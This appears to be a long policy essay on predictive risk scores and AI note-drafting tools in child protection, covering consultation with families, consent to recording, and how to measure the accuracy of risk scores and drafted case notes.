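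### From newborns to intake, and the debate in 2026

The ministry then moved the model to intake, where social workers decide how to respond to a reported concern, and tested it on old cases. It planned to give two groups of workers about 20 anonymised cases, show the score to only one group, and compare both groups' decisions with those of an expert panel. The eventual report concluded that the score could improve decisions. According to Vine's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017), it also found that more Māori children would be referred under the model than under existing practice, for reasons nobody yet understood. The report recommended early engagement with Māori academics and service providers before any implementation, much as Blank and colleagues had asked four years earlier.

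New Zealand's published plans still include no such score. In June 2026, Oranga Tamariki (2026), the agency now responsible for child protection, answered an information request by listing the AI systems it had introduced or was introducing, and none rates children's risk. The agency does still build models from case data. *Measuring Case Complexity Part 2 Model* (McCann, O’Donnell and Apatov, 2025) presents one developed for the agency to measure how complex a case is.

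The argument over these tools has come back, however. In March 2026, Information for Practice's *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* (2026) listed an article from The Conversation on the opportunities and dangers of using them more actively. Critics still argue that scores built on past data entrench social biases, as Keddell (2026) summarises in *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare*. Keddell adds that the scores are not necessarily more accurate than people.

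Supporters and critics of risk scoring can both use the latest figures from New Zealand's Independent Children's Monitor. Aroturuki Tamariki's *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety* (2026) reports that Māori make up 27 per cent of the youth population and 68 per cent of those in care. Among Māori children reported in the past year, a quarter had ten or more earlier reports. A supporter will see children whom the agency keeps failing to notice, while a critic will see a record inflated by other people's suspicion, which a model would then use as evidence. More data of the same kind won't settle this disagreement, which is a reason to involve Māori organisations in deciding how much a report should count.

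### Allegheny's more open process

Allegheny County scores a family only after someone has reported it, which removes the feature of the New Zealand plan that most alarmed people. The county was also much more open than New Zealand. It held public meetings, commissioned an ethics review, and published both the review, with a written reply, and the model's methodology.

Dare reviewed the ethics again, this time with Eileen Gambrill, a social work scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. They judged the tool ethically appropriate, subject to conditions. As Dare had in New Zealand, they compared screening with the tool to screening without it. They argued that screeners would judge risk either way, with incomplete information and a good deal of inconsistency, so the county should ask whether the score would help them do it better. If it would, refusing to use the score would also harm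 people.

The argument is strong if the decision is the one the county has described. It is much less useful to a parent who thinks the hotline investigates too many poor families, because it takes the hotline as given. Openness also didn't give families reported to the hotline a way to opt out of the AFST, although parents of newborns can opt out of scoring for Hello Baby.

In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Logan Stapleton and colleagues asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They ran seven design workshops with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and child welfare workers. Participants feared that the models would perpetuate or worsen the system's existing problems. They objected to the agency's power over families as much as to the statistics. They suggested other uses for the data that would support families, and changes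 that needed little or no technology.

The views of thirty-five workshop participants can show what a consultation will miss if it starts by asking how to improve the model, but not how common those views are.

The county has answered that some of the fears did not match the evidence. That answer is fairer for some fears than for others. A parent in Allegheny who believes that the investigator at her door has seen her score is wrong, and the county can say so. If she believes that the score merely repeats the agency's habits, the hospital checks suggest that she is partly wrong, though they are less reassuring about Black children. If she says the score predicts what the agency will do to her family, she is close to the truth, because the model is built to predict removal.

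A parent can accept every published accuracy figure and still not want an agency that can take her children to have a better tool for choosing whom to visit. More validation studies would not address this fear of the agency's power. The county could respond by limiting what the score may trigger, or by giving parents' representatives a vote on the thresholds.

### Who has been asked about generative tools

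Research on attitudes to generative tools has so far concentrated on carers and social workers rather than on families in child protection cases. A survey experiment in 2026 included 1,127 carers in England. Researchers have also interviewed social workers in the UK, and a 2025 participatory design study, in which future users help to shape a tool, involved practitioners. It is sensible to consult these groups, and social workers in particular know whether a generated draft saves them time.

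But parents under investigation are in a different position from all of them. A carer who talks to a council is often asking for support, and the record helps to support that request. In an investigation, the record can be used as evidence against the parent. Apart from the worker and the children, only the parents know what was said in the room. An agency that relies on existing research has probably not heard from these parents, so it will have to ask them itself.

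### A consultation with the power to refuse

The first difficulty is deciding when to consult. Blank and colleagues observed that people consulted early have nothing definite to discuss, but once officials have worked out the details, they are reluctant to change them. Boyle made much the same point eight years later.

An agency can consult families, communities and caseworkers twice, and drafting software makes this easy. Before it approaches any supplier, it can ask them what is wrong with its records and whether software should be used on them at all. It can then use a trial template to produce drafts from a few invented visits, and share those drafts for comment. Parents don't need to understand language models to notice that a draft leaves out the neighbour who feeds the children.

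The table sets out one possible arrangement. What matters most is the right-hand column, which consultations usually leave out.

| Decision still open | Who is asked | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to seek a tool, and for which job | Parents who have been through an investigation, young people who have been in care, parents' lawyers, caseworkers | A panel of these people can reject the plan. Only the agency's director can overrule it, in a signed public reply |
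| Which template, prompt and product to use | The same panel, with sample drafts in front of it | The agency can't sign the contract until the panel has approved the template |
| Whether to use the tool with Indigenous families | The tribe or other body that represents them | That body can refuse on behalf of its own families |
| Whether to extend a pilot | Families whose visits the pilot covered, and the workers who used it | Either group can require an outside review before the pilot grows |

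The agency should pay parents for their time and give them far longer than the two weeks Blackstock had. It should recruit some of them through lawyers or parents' groups, because the parents it picks itself may be those who got on well with it. Caseworkers also need a safeguard, because those with doubts may not voice them in front of a manager who has championed the product. A written right to keep typing their own notes would help, and the agency could learn from how many workers used it.

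Allegheny's published reply to its ethics review is a good format for reporting the results of a consultation. An agency using this format lists each objection, says what it changed or why it changed nothing, and publishes the list on its website before signing the contract. Readers can then see whether the consultation had any effect.

One argument against giving a panel this much power is that elected officials answer for child protection, and a small unelected group could block a tool that would give workers more time with children. For that reason, the override in the first row leaves the final decision with someone accountable, who must explain it in public.

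### When the tool arrives in an update

An agency may start using office software in casework without ever making a distinct decision to do so, which leaves no clear point at which to consult anyone. Oranga Tamariki's June 2026 list includes Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which staff can use for meeting minutes, document drafting and summaries. A more powerful version, which can search the emails and shared files that a user is entitled to open, was in a limited pilot, with wider release planned subject to a business case. The agency describes the purpose as staff productivity, but that description doesn't rule out a social worker uploading the transcript of a meeting with a family.

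When asked what safety and security protocols its AI tools had to pass, Oranga Tamariki named cybersecurity certification, privacy impact assessments, a steering committee, an acceptable use policy and a small pilot for each tool. It did not mention families or Māori organisations, but it had not been asked about consultation, so the omission doesn't prove that there was none. By contrast, the Social Investment Agency's *Predictive Modelling* lists three reports on the risk model and eleven outside reviews of them, even though no social worker ever used the model on a live case.

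Part of the explanation is how agencies buy these products. Creative HQ, a New Zealand innovation consultancy, complains that agencies add Copilot licences through existing Microsoft contracts without the scrutiny a new tool would get. It suggests classifying the work as well as the tool, which seems right for child protection. Summarising a family's file needs consultation whichever product is used and whether or not the agency paid extra for it, while formatting a training leaflet with Copilot does not.

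An agency can create the missing decision point by having its IT department switch off new AI features by default in any system that holds case records, and by treating each request to switch one on as a proposal for the panel. It can also publish its assessments of AI tools, as Aroturuki Tamariki did with its *Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). That assessment recommends compulsory training and spot checks, and says the organisation should consider publishing a statement on how it uses generative AI. Aroturuki Tamariki proposes mostly back-office uses, so an agency that writes records for judges to read has more reason to publish its assessments.

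### Asking a parent for permission to record

Consultation settles what an agency may offer to do, but not what happens when an investigator visits a mother at home and asks whether she minds being recorded. The mother knows that the investigator's report could lead to a court case, and she may well agree because she thinks refusing will look like hiding something.

The law does not resolve this. Pennsylvania generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it, so an investigator there has to ask, but consent given out of fear would probably satisfy the rule. Under British data protection law, consent is a doubtful basis for handling data where one side has much more power than the other. A council can therefore rely on its public duties as the legal ground for handling the recording, and may tell the mother about it without giving her a choice. Dare's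 recommendation that families be free to decline was about offers of help. Here the visit is not optional, so any real choice has to be about whether to allow the recording.

The investigator can make it easier for a mother to refuse recording by saying at the start that she is equally happy to take notes by hand. The agency can forbid investigators to write up a refusal as a lack of cooperation, and a supervisor can check a sample of files for phrases such as "Mother declined to be recorded", which would still tell the judge about the refusal. The mother should be able to stop the recording halfway through. The investigator should explain the recording, the drafting software and the agency's retention period for the audio separately, because the mother might accept one and not another. The recording also picks up people who haven't been asked for consent, such as a six-year-old child or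 a neighbour who drops in.

A parent may benefit from letting a caseworker record their conversation. If the language model's draft note says that she leaves her children alone but omits the neighbour who watches them, the recording is her best proof that she mentioned him. An agency that deletes the recording once the caseworker approves the note destroys that proof before she knows she needs it. The agency could offer her a copy of the recording and the draft, and give her time to challenge the draft before it deletes the audio. She would then have a reason to agree other than fear of the investigator.

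## Measuring the accuracy of a risk score

A panel that can refuse a risk tool will want to know how often the tool is wrong. Developers usually report the AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks children by risk. A parent on the panel is more likely to ask how many families the agency will visit because of a false alarm, and how many children in danger it will miss. Those numbers depend on the agency's threshold and on how often the predicted event happens, so two agencies can use the same model, with the same AUC, and get very different results.

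### One tool and 10,000 referrals

Suppose an agency takes 10,000 referrals, each about a different child, and 800 of the children enter care within two years. Its tool flags 1,000 referrals as high risk, including the referrals for 320 of those 800 children.

| | Enters care | Stays at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 480 | 8,520 | 9,000 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

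The positive predictive value is 320 out of 1,000, or 32 per cent, and the tool flags the other 680 children in error. Its sensitivity, the share of removals that it flags in advance, is 320 out of 800, or 40 per cent, so it misses 480 children. Its specificity, the share of children who stay at home that it does not flag, is 8,520 out of 9,200, or 92.6 per cent.

Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when the event is rare. A supplier could add the 320 and the 8,520 and advertise a tool that is "88 per cent accurate", but software that never flagged anyone would be right 92 per cent of the time.

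Pairing every child who enters care with every child who does not gives 7.36 million pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the child who enters care has the higher score, with each tie counting as half a pair. If the flag is the only score, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, about 0.66. A good scale from 1 to 20 would separate more of the pairs and raise the AUC. But many of those pairs make no difference to the agency's decisions. A model's AUC rises when it gives a 6 to a child who enters care and a 3 to one who does not, even if the agency acts only on scores of 18 and above.

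Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. If the tool gives each flagged child a 32 per cent chance of removal, and 32 per cent of them are removed, it is well calibrated for that group as a whole. If it displayed 64 per cent instead, the ranking, the flags and the AUC would stay the same, but screeners would think the risk was twice as high as it is.

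The AFST ranks referrals by predicted risk and divides them into 20 equal groups, so a score from 1 to 20 shows a referral's group, not its probability. In its 2019 account of version 2, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that about 55 per cent of the children who scored 20 entered care within two years. An official who hears that a child scored "20 out of 20" could easily think the child is almost certain to enter care, so an agency should publish the observed rate beside each score.

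### The same tool where removal is rare

Suppose another agency buys the tool, and only 2 per cent of its referrals end in removal. The tool still flags 40 per cent of the children who will enter care and 7.4 per cent of those who will not, so it separates the two groups as well as before.

| | Base rate 8 per cent | Base rate 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Children who enter care | 800 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 320 | 80 |
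| Flagged in error | 680 | 724 |
| Missed | 480 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 32 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Sensitivity | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| AUC of the flag | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Nine out of ten flags are now wrong, although the AUC and the sensitivity have not changed. The false flags come from the much larger number of children who were never going to enter care. If the software still puts a flagged child's risk at 32 per cent, it overstates the risk about threefold. A buyer can calculate this before signing a contract, using the supplier's figures for sensitivity and specificity and the buyer's own removal rate. The same arithmetic applies when an agency moves a model from hotline referrals to all newborns, because removal is far less common among children whom nobody has reported.

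### New Zealand's newborn model

Of the models discussed here, the version for nearly all newborns that New Zealand's ministry tested has the highest AUC, between 0.87 and 0.89. *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* covers children born from 2007 to 2010, more than 60,000 a year. The model predicted which children would have an official finding of maltreatment by the age of two, as between 2.3 and 2.8 per cent did. The researchers built it on 70 per cent of a sample from each year's births and calculated the AUC on the rest. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children* describes the predictive power of the earlier University of Auckland prototype as "fair, approaching good". It reports that the families on benefits whom the prototype covered accounted for 83 per cent of the children with a finding by age five.

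The ministry's researchers then applied the model built on 2010 births to children born in 2007 and counted findings up to age five. By that age, 4.8 per cent of the children had a finding.

| Share of births flagged | Children flagged | Flagged with no finding by five | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | 623 | 360 | 42.2 per cent | 8.7 per cent |
| Top 3 per cent | 1,868 | 1,234 | 33.9 per cent | 21.1 per cent |
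| Top 5 per cent | 3,114 | 2,163 | 30.5 per cent | 31.6 per cent |
| Top 10 per cent | 6,227 | 4,642 | 25.5 per cent | 52.7 per cent |
| Top 20 per cent | 12,455 | 10,197 | 18.1 per cent | 75.1 per cent |

Even in the top 1 per cent of scores, most children had no finding by their fifth birthday. To flag three quarters of the children who did have one, the ministry would have had to approach 12,455 families, more than 10,000 of which had no later finding.

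The researchers judged this good compared with other tools. They used Leventhal's 1988 guide, under which a tool should have a positive predictive value of at least 25 per cent, a sensitivity of 40 to 60 per cent and a specificity of at least 90 per cent. The model meets all three criteria if the ministry flags between 7 and 10 per cent of births. Leventhal accepted a positive predictive value as low as 25 per cent because perhaps another quarter of the flagged families would have other parenting problems and would probably benefit from help. That is reasonable for an offer of support, as New Zealand intended, but not for a hotline.

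The figures also depend on how long the researchers followed the children. Flagging the top 5 per cent of scores captured 41.5 per cent of the children with a finding by age one, but only 31.6 per cent of those with a finding by age five, because a score made at birth cannot reflect later changes in the family. The positive predictive value rises with age, since flagged children have more time to receive a finding. A supplier could quote sensitivity at age one and predictive value at age five, and both figures would be accurate, but the tool would look better than if both were reported at the same age.

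Some of the measured errors came from matching records. The ministry's databases had no common identity number, so software matched people by name and date of birth. When staff checked 527 children by hand, they agreed with the software's cautious matching in 95.3 per cent of cases overall but only 82.4 per cent where the child had a maltreatment finding. Child protection workers often open a file without verifying anyone's identity, so the children with findings, who mattered most to the test, were the hardest to match. A looser matching rule improved the measured accuracy but sometimes attached one adult's history to another.

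### Three versions of the Allegheny tool

The AFST's developers tested it on referrals from 2010 to 2014. In the table, each child counts once per referral, so a child with two referrals counts twice.

| Version and model | Tested on | Event within two years | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, removal | 13,031 screened in | Removal | 0.76 |
| Version 1, re-referral | 10,038 screened out | Another referral | 0.72 |
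| Version 2 | 13,577 screened in | Removal | 0.76 |
| Version 3 | No figure in the county's 2024 review | Removal | No figure |

The version 1 results were too favourable, as the builders later acknowledged. They had divided their records into a set for building the model and a set for testing it, and kept each child in only one set, but siblings could be in different sets. Siblings share parents, so they share most of the facts that the model uses, and they often enter care together. A model can score well on such a test by matching children to siblings in the data used to build it. For version 2, the builders kept all the children on a referral in the same set.

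Having siblings split between the training and test data may have greatly inflated the measured accuracy of one method, the random forest, which combines many decision trees. In 2017 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published an AUC of 0.88 for a random forest, against 0.77 for the regression then in use, and the tool's builders recommended adding a random-forest flag. In the version 2 tests, a random forest reached only 0.76, no better than a much simpler model. The builders do not say why the figure fell, and the data had also changed, but the siblings are the most likely explanation because a random forest can memorise families more easily than a regression can. Anyone judging a supplier's test should ask whether children from the same household were in both the training and test data.

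The predictive values in the reports are hard to compare because they were calculated differently. Under version 1, about 22 per cent of the children in the mandatory screen-in group entered care within two years. For version 2's high-risk flag, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives 47.6 per cent in a table and "around 43 percent" in the text, with a sensitivity of roughly 54 per cent. The version 1 figure covers all referrals, while the version 2 figure covers only those that screeners had sent for investigation, where removal is more common. The version 2 figure also counts a flag as correct if any child on the referral enters care. Both choices raise the percentage without improving the model, so the higher figure does not mean that the tool became twice as accurate.

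The county also reported that 49 per cent of the deaths and critical injuries in its records (60 of 123) fell into version 1's mandatory group. Most of those referrals came at the same time as the injury or after it, and a call about a child who is already in hospital is easy to score as high risk, so the figure does not measure prediction.

Screeners used version 2 for only about eight months before version 3 replaced it in July 2019. The most detailed accuracy figures for the AFST therefore describe a model the county has retired, tested on referrals now more than twelve years old. The data a tool receives in use can also become different from the data used to build it. By 2018 the county's benefits records no longer matched those behind version 1, and diagnoses in its mental health records followed new categories. The builders removed the benefits fields and most of the mental health fields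 from version 2. An agency can discover such a mismatch only by measuring accuracy again on current cases, and it should publish the result each time it changes the model.

### How earlier decisions shape the test

All these tests compare a score with the recorded outcome, which the agency helped to decide. The teacher's referral about the hungry six-year-old shows how selective labels arise. If the screener screens it out, nobody learns whether an investigation would have led to removal, and the builders of a removal model leave the case out of their data. If she screens it in and the agency arranges a night-time sitter, the boy stays at home and the data show no removal. If the investigator instead finds drugs in the flat, the boy may enter care, and the data then show a removal. The boy and his mother are the same in each case, but the label the model learns from depends on what the agency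 did.

For version 2, the builders trained the model on the 45,801 records, out of 82,211, in which screeners had chosen to investigate, and tested it on records from the same group. But in use, the tool scores every referral that reaches the screening decision, including the kinds that screeners used to dismiss. The published AUC does not measure the tool's accuracy on the other 36,410 records, and the removals within the tested group partly reflect how thoroughly investigators looked.

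An invented example shows how far this can distort an AUC. Suppose 100 children come from families with earlier agency records and 100 from families without, and ten children in each group are in equal danger. Investigators look closely at the families with records and remove all ten, but find only two of the ten in the other group. A model that only scores families with records higher would have an AUC of about 0.68 against the recorded removals, which looks respectable for this field, but 0.5 against the actual danger, the same as guessing. Testing the model on held-back records would not expose the problem, because the same investigators produced those records.

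*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), an audit of a system that scores millions of children, found signs of this loop. A child was almost nine times more likely to get a high-risk prediction if a relative had passed through the child protection agency, though some of that difference may reflect real risk that runs in families. The audit also found that every month the model scored a population of children unlike any in its training data, so its accuracy for them was unknown.

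In 2022, a risk tool in Mie Prefecture, Japan, gave a score of 39 per cent for a young girl whose nursery had reported suspected abuse. She died the following year, and news reports gave the impression that staff had left her at home because of the score. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) explain in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* that staff had made their decision the day before anyone ran the tool, and that 39 per cent was the share of similar past cases in which the agency had taken the child into temporary custody. Because the tool's target was past decisions, the score could have been perfectly calibrated as a description of what the agency usually did, but it was not an estimate of the girl's chance of being harmed.

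Selective labels can also make a model look worse than it is. If an agency gives good help to a high-scoring family and the child stays safely at home, the high score counts as a false alarm. Once a tool is in use, the errors become even harder to separate, because high scores lead to more investigations, some of which lead to removals. The positive predictive value can then rise even though the model has not improved. The hospital check was worth doing despite its limits because a doctor's diagnosis does not depend on who investigated.

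### Poor results in England and Japan

In a 2020 study in England, the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care built 24 models with four local authorities to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child would enter care within a year of an assessment. Before looking at the results, the centre set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision. As CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* reports, none of the models reached it. To calculate average precision, a researcher ranks the children from highest score to lowest, works out the positive predictive value down to each child who had the outcome, and averages those values. Ranking the children at random would give an average precision of roughly the base rate, which was between 2 and 7 per cent for seven of the eight outcomes.

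Ten of the models had an AUC above 0.65. The researchers called this an "easy win" because it came from recognising the many children who were not at risk. On average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*.

Those results are closer to New Zealand's than the two teams' conclusions suggest. With the top 3 per cent of births flagged, New Zealand's model missed almost four in five of the children with a finding by age five, and about two thirds of its flags were wrong. It would have failed the English test by a wide margin, since its predictive value was only 42 per cent among the highest 1 per cent of scores. The comparison is loose because the models predicted different outcomes. Still, the New Zealand team called such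 performance good, while the English team found no evidence that its models worked well. Much of that disagreement comes from the standards they used, since the English researchers asked whether the predictions were good enough to rely on and New Zealand's asked whether they beat earlier tools.

ADCS, the association of England's directors of children's services, replied that the study had not tried to settle whether such models could ever work, and thought them worth exploring further. That is fair, because records from four authorities cannot rule out a better model elsewhere. But the study's pass mark was lower than the researchers would have wanted before anyone used a model on real families, so the result counts against buying a model because of its AUC.

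Japan's national tool failed a different kind of test, a comparison with the judgement of senior staff. The Japanese government had spent about a billion yen since 2021 on software to help decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. The software was built using about 5,000 abuse records. A worker filled in 91 items, such as whether the child had an injury, and it returned scores from 0 to 100. Kishimoto and Kudo report that child guidance centres in ten local governments then tried it on 100 past cases. Senior staff thought the custody score was too high in 13 cases and too low in 41, and in eight the range was too wide to use. The national Children and Families Agency postponed the release.

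The trade press article *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) reported that the tool was wrong about 60 per cent of the time. More precisely, managers disagreed with the score or could not use it in 62 cases out of 100. Nobody compared the scores with what later happened to the children, and the managers may have been wrong in some of those cases. Their objections were specific, though. The form recorded whether a child was injured but not how badly, and an official said that it left out weight loss. A tool that gives low scores to cases experienced staff consider grave is dangerous enough to hold back without waiting for outcome data.

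The agency now wants to build a model on free text instead of tick-boxes, and has budgeted for software that transcribes and summarises interviews and phone calls. Free text could supply the information about severity that the form left out. When the English researchers added text from social workers' records to their models, it did not reliably help. They used older methods than today's language models, so a new attempt might do better, but it would need its own test against later events.

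### The tool against existing practice

A tool with many errors may still be better than the current way of deciding. The simplest alternative to a model is a fixed rule. The builders of version 1 tried one that classed a referral as high risk if anyone on it had been in at least two other referrals during the past year. This rule classed 21 per cent of referrals as high risk, and 15 per cent of those led to removal within two years. Of the same number of referrals with the highest model scores, 27 per cent led to removal within two years.

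The usual alternative in the United States is the Structured Decision Making questionnaire. A team led by Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's builders, compared it with a model built from California's child protection records. In its 2024 review, Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports the results for the 7 per cent of children whom each method rated as highest risk. In the model's group, 74.9 per cent later entered foster care, against 50.3 per cent in the questionnaire's group, and 29.5 per cent had three further referrals, against 12.7 per cent.

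This is a better comparison than the one in the 2017 report, which compared Allegheny's model with a California study of the questionnaire that covered different families and had a shorter follow-up. But the review does not give the sample size or the follow-up period, and the percentages are surprisingly high, given that in the older California study only 13 per cent of the families in the questionnaire's top 7 per cent had a child removed within 18 months. The newer study must have used a different population, period or definition. The gap of almost 25 points is good evidence that the model ranked those children better, but another agency should not expect three quarters of its highest-scoring children to enter care.

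Allegheny had no such questionnaire before 2016, so the comparison there is with the screeners' own judgement. The county says screeners investigated nearly half of the lowest-risk referrals and turned away a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The developers' 2017 figures support the second number but put the first at 24 per cent. The county's later figure may come from a newer version of the score, or from confusion with the overall screen-in rate, which was 47 per cent. Both numbers also define risk by the model's own score, so any disagreement between the screeners and the model counts as the screeners' mistake.

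A fairer comparison gives the screeners and the model the same number of investigations and counts how many of the children later removed from home each would have selected. The 2017 figures from Allegheny County Department of Human Services allow a rough comparison of this kind. Screeners investigated about half of the referred children, and that half included roughly 70 per cent of those removed within two years. The model's high and mandatory groups, also about half of the total, included roughly 80 per cent. The comparison favours the model because the figures include records used to build it, but it also favours the screeners because their investigations led to some of the removals.

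On this estimate the model does better, by about one removal in ten. Its advantage is less clear in the rarest and worst cases. Screeners had screened out 10 of the 21 children who later died or suffered critical injuries, and the model did not clearly do better on the calls it could rate. Screeners also heard the caller describe what had happened, which version 1 did not take into account, so the county had reason to expect screeners and the model to do better together than either would alone. Accuracy on past records does not show whether using the scores reduces harm to children. *Better Together?* (2025) examined that question in a field experiment that made scores available for one group of cases but not for a control group.

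## Measuring the accuracy of drafted notes and recommendations

A drafted note contains dozens of separate statements, and no later event shows which of them were true, so its accuracy can't be measured with an AUC. A supplier that quotes one accuracy figure for drafted notes has chosen what to count, and a buyer needs to know what the supplier counted.

Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports that British councils have no detailed comparison of how accurate or biased the different transcription tools are. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed social workers from 17 councils and found that councils evaluate the tools more for efficiency than for their effect on people who use care, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

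Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told a February 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that Magic Notes had made case records more detailed and accurate. He cited happier staff and savings of up to nine hours a week in the pilot, but gave no count of errors. His council requires staff to edit every note, which is sensible, but edits reveal only the errors that staff notice.

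### A transcript, a summary and a recommendation

Morgan described the tool as a Dictaphone with a typewriter built in, but he also said that it produces a list of actions after a supervision meeting, which goes beyond transcription. According to Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust*, some "transcription" products also support decisions. An agency needs a separate test for each of these functions.

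| Claim about the product | What an auditor compares the output with | Can later events test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript is faithful | The recording, word by word | No |
| The summary is fair | The recording or file, and a judgement about which facts matter | No |
| The recommendation is sound | What happened next, or the opinion of experienced staff | Partly, because the agency's response changes what happens |

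Suppliers usually score transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of words added, dropped or replaced, divided by the number spoken. If an hour's visit contains 8,000 words, a transcript with an error rate of 1 per cent has about 80 mistakes. A missing "not" counts the same as a missing "um". Word error rate also doesn't measure the accuracy of the summary, which can leave out a neighbour mentioned during the visit even when the transcript is perfect.

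### Auditing a note claim by claim

Suppose an agency audits the draft note from the visit to the two children who are alone at night. Before she sees the draft, the auditor listens to the recording and lists the facts that a supervisor or judge would need. Without that list she would probably miss omissions, because a fluent note has no visible gaps. She then splits the draft into single claims and checks each one against the recording. If the draft were a summary of the family's history, she would check it against the file instead. The table gives invented examples of errors she might find.

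| Draft | Recording | Error | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The children are frightened at night." | Nobody says this | Fabrication | The supervisor thinks the children are already suffering harm |
| No mention of a neighbour | Mother says a neighbour looks in at about 11 | Omission | The family seems more isolated than it is |
| "Mother said the boy fell off his scooter." | The boy says so before his mother speaks | Wrong attribution | The explanation seems to come from the person under suspicion |
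| "Mother's sister will stay overnight." | Mother has asked her sister, who has not replied | Change of certainty | The supervisor closes the case, believing an adult will be there |
| "Mother admitted that she works nights." | Mother mentions her shifts without being asked | Change of tone | A judge thinks she was hiding something |

These errors need different weights. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers, quoted in BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, warn that inaccurate records could lead to wrong decisions about people's care. An agency could score an error zero if nobody would act on it, one if it might mislead a later reader, and ten if it could change a decision about safety, services or court. To check the weights, it can give one supervisor the draft and another a corrected version, and see whether they would act differently. The weighted total is useful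 for comparing two products on the same visits, but the agency should still report serious errors separately, because otherwise ten small slips would count the same as one invented injury.

Fabrications and omissions also need separate rates. If 2 of the draft's 40 claims have no support in the recording, the fabrication rate is 5 per cent. If the auditor listed 20 important facts and the draft lacks 4 of them, the omission rate is 20 per cent. If the supplier then shortens its notes, removing both fabrications but losing three more facts, the fabrication rate falls to zero and the omission rate rises to 35 per cent. This will look like an improvement if the supplier's brochure gives only the fabrication rate.

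### Testing the auditors

Auditors make mistakes and disagree with one another. For *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks* (Stoll, Perron and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers with social work training read 100 child protection reports from Zurich and decided whether each parent had failed to cooperate. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.71 for mothers and 0.65 for fathers on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A test that relied on either reviewer alone would have counted some reasonable answers as errors.

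Two people should independently audit some of the same notes, and the agency should publish how often they agree. They will probably agree more often on whether a claim in a note appears in the recording than on whether an omission matters.

A language model could check every note for much less money, but the agency has to test it first. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts from ten documents and asked a language model to review it. The model missed nine of the ten wrong publication dates and all 40 cells that the researchers had moved to the wrong document or column. It caught one of the four unrelated pieces of text they inserted, and for two of the others it cited pages where the text supposedly appeared.

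Missing swapped entries is a serious failing for a checker in child protection, where it matters whether the mother or the neighbour said something. Newer models may do better, and an agency can test this by planting 50 errors in accurate notes, including statements attributed to the wrong person, and counting how many the checker catches.

It should also include untouched notes, since a checker that flags everything would catch all 50. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), a study of company filings, used similar controls. Its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was not told which group each record came from and applied stricter criteria than the original instructions. To test whether the stricter criteria explained the failures, the same model reread records under the original instructions. It again failed 381 of 448 records that had failed before, and accepted 61 of 62 that had passed.

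### Running the same input again

A language model can produce a different draft each time it runs, so an audit of one draft per visit misses this variation. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation on real child welfare records. They used gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, to label investigation summaries from a Midwestern state by type of drug. They ran about 15,000 records through the model twice with the same prompt and settings. The two runs agreed on whether there was a substance problem in 99.1 per cent of records, and on stimulants in 92.1 per cent.

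The stimulant figure looks reassuring mainly because most records had no stimulant label in either run. The paper counts 1,647 records that received the label in both runs and 484 that received it in only one, so the runs disagreed on 23 per cent of the records labelled "stimulant" at least once. The same calculation gives 15 per cent for opioids and 4 per cent for alcohol.

*The Judge Variable* (2025) reports a similar spread in a model's reading of child custody rulings. One run found 56 of 65 joint custody outcomes, and another found 64. A model's output can vary more in free text than in a label. To measure this variation, an agency could have the software draft notes five times for each of 30 recorded visits, then count the important facts that appear in only some of a visit's drafts. If the neighbour appears in three of five drafts, whether the judge reads about her depends partly on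 chance.

Each of these results applies to one version of a model, which a supplier can replace. *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2025) recommends models that an agency runs on its own computers, because nobody else can change them. An agency that buys an online service can ask for a fixed version in the contract and repeat the audit before it accepts a new one.

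### How many notes to audit

If an agency audits 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 notes without a serious error is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. An agency that produces 50,000 notes a year could therefore have about 500 with a serious error. When an audit finds no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of notes audited gives roughly the upper limit of the error rate.

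| Notes audited, with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Notes affected out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 50 |

Checking a few hundred records or fewer can leave the true error rate uncertain, even when the check finds no errors. In a study by Perron and colleagues, a reviewer checked the model's opioid labels on 100 records and found them all correct. The study gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 96.3 to 100 per cent for accuracy, so as many as one label in 27 could be wrong. Similarly, if an agency finds three serious errors in 300 notes, its best estimate of the error rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

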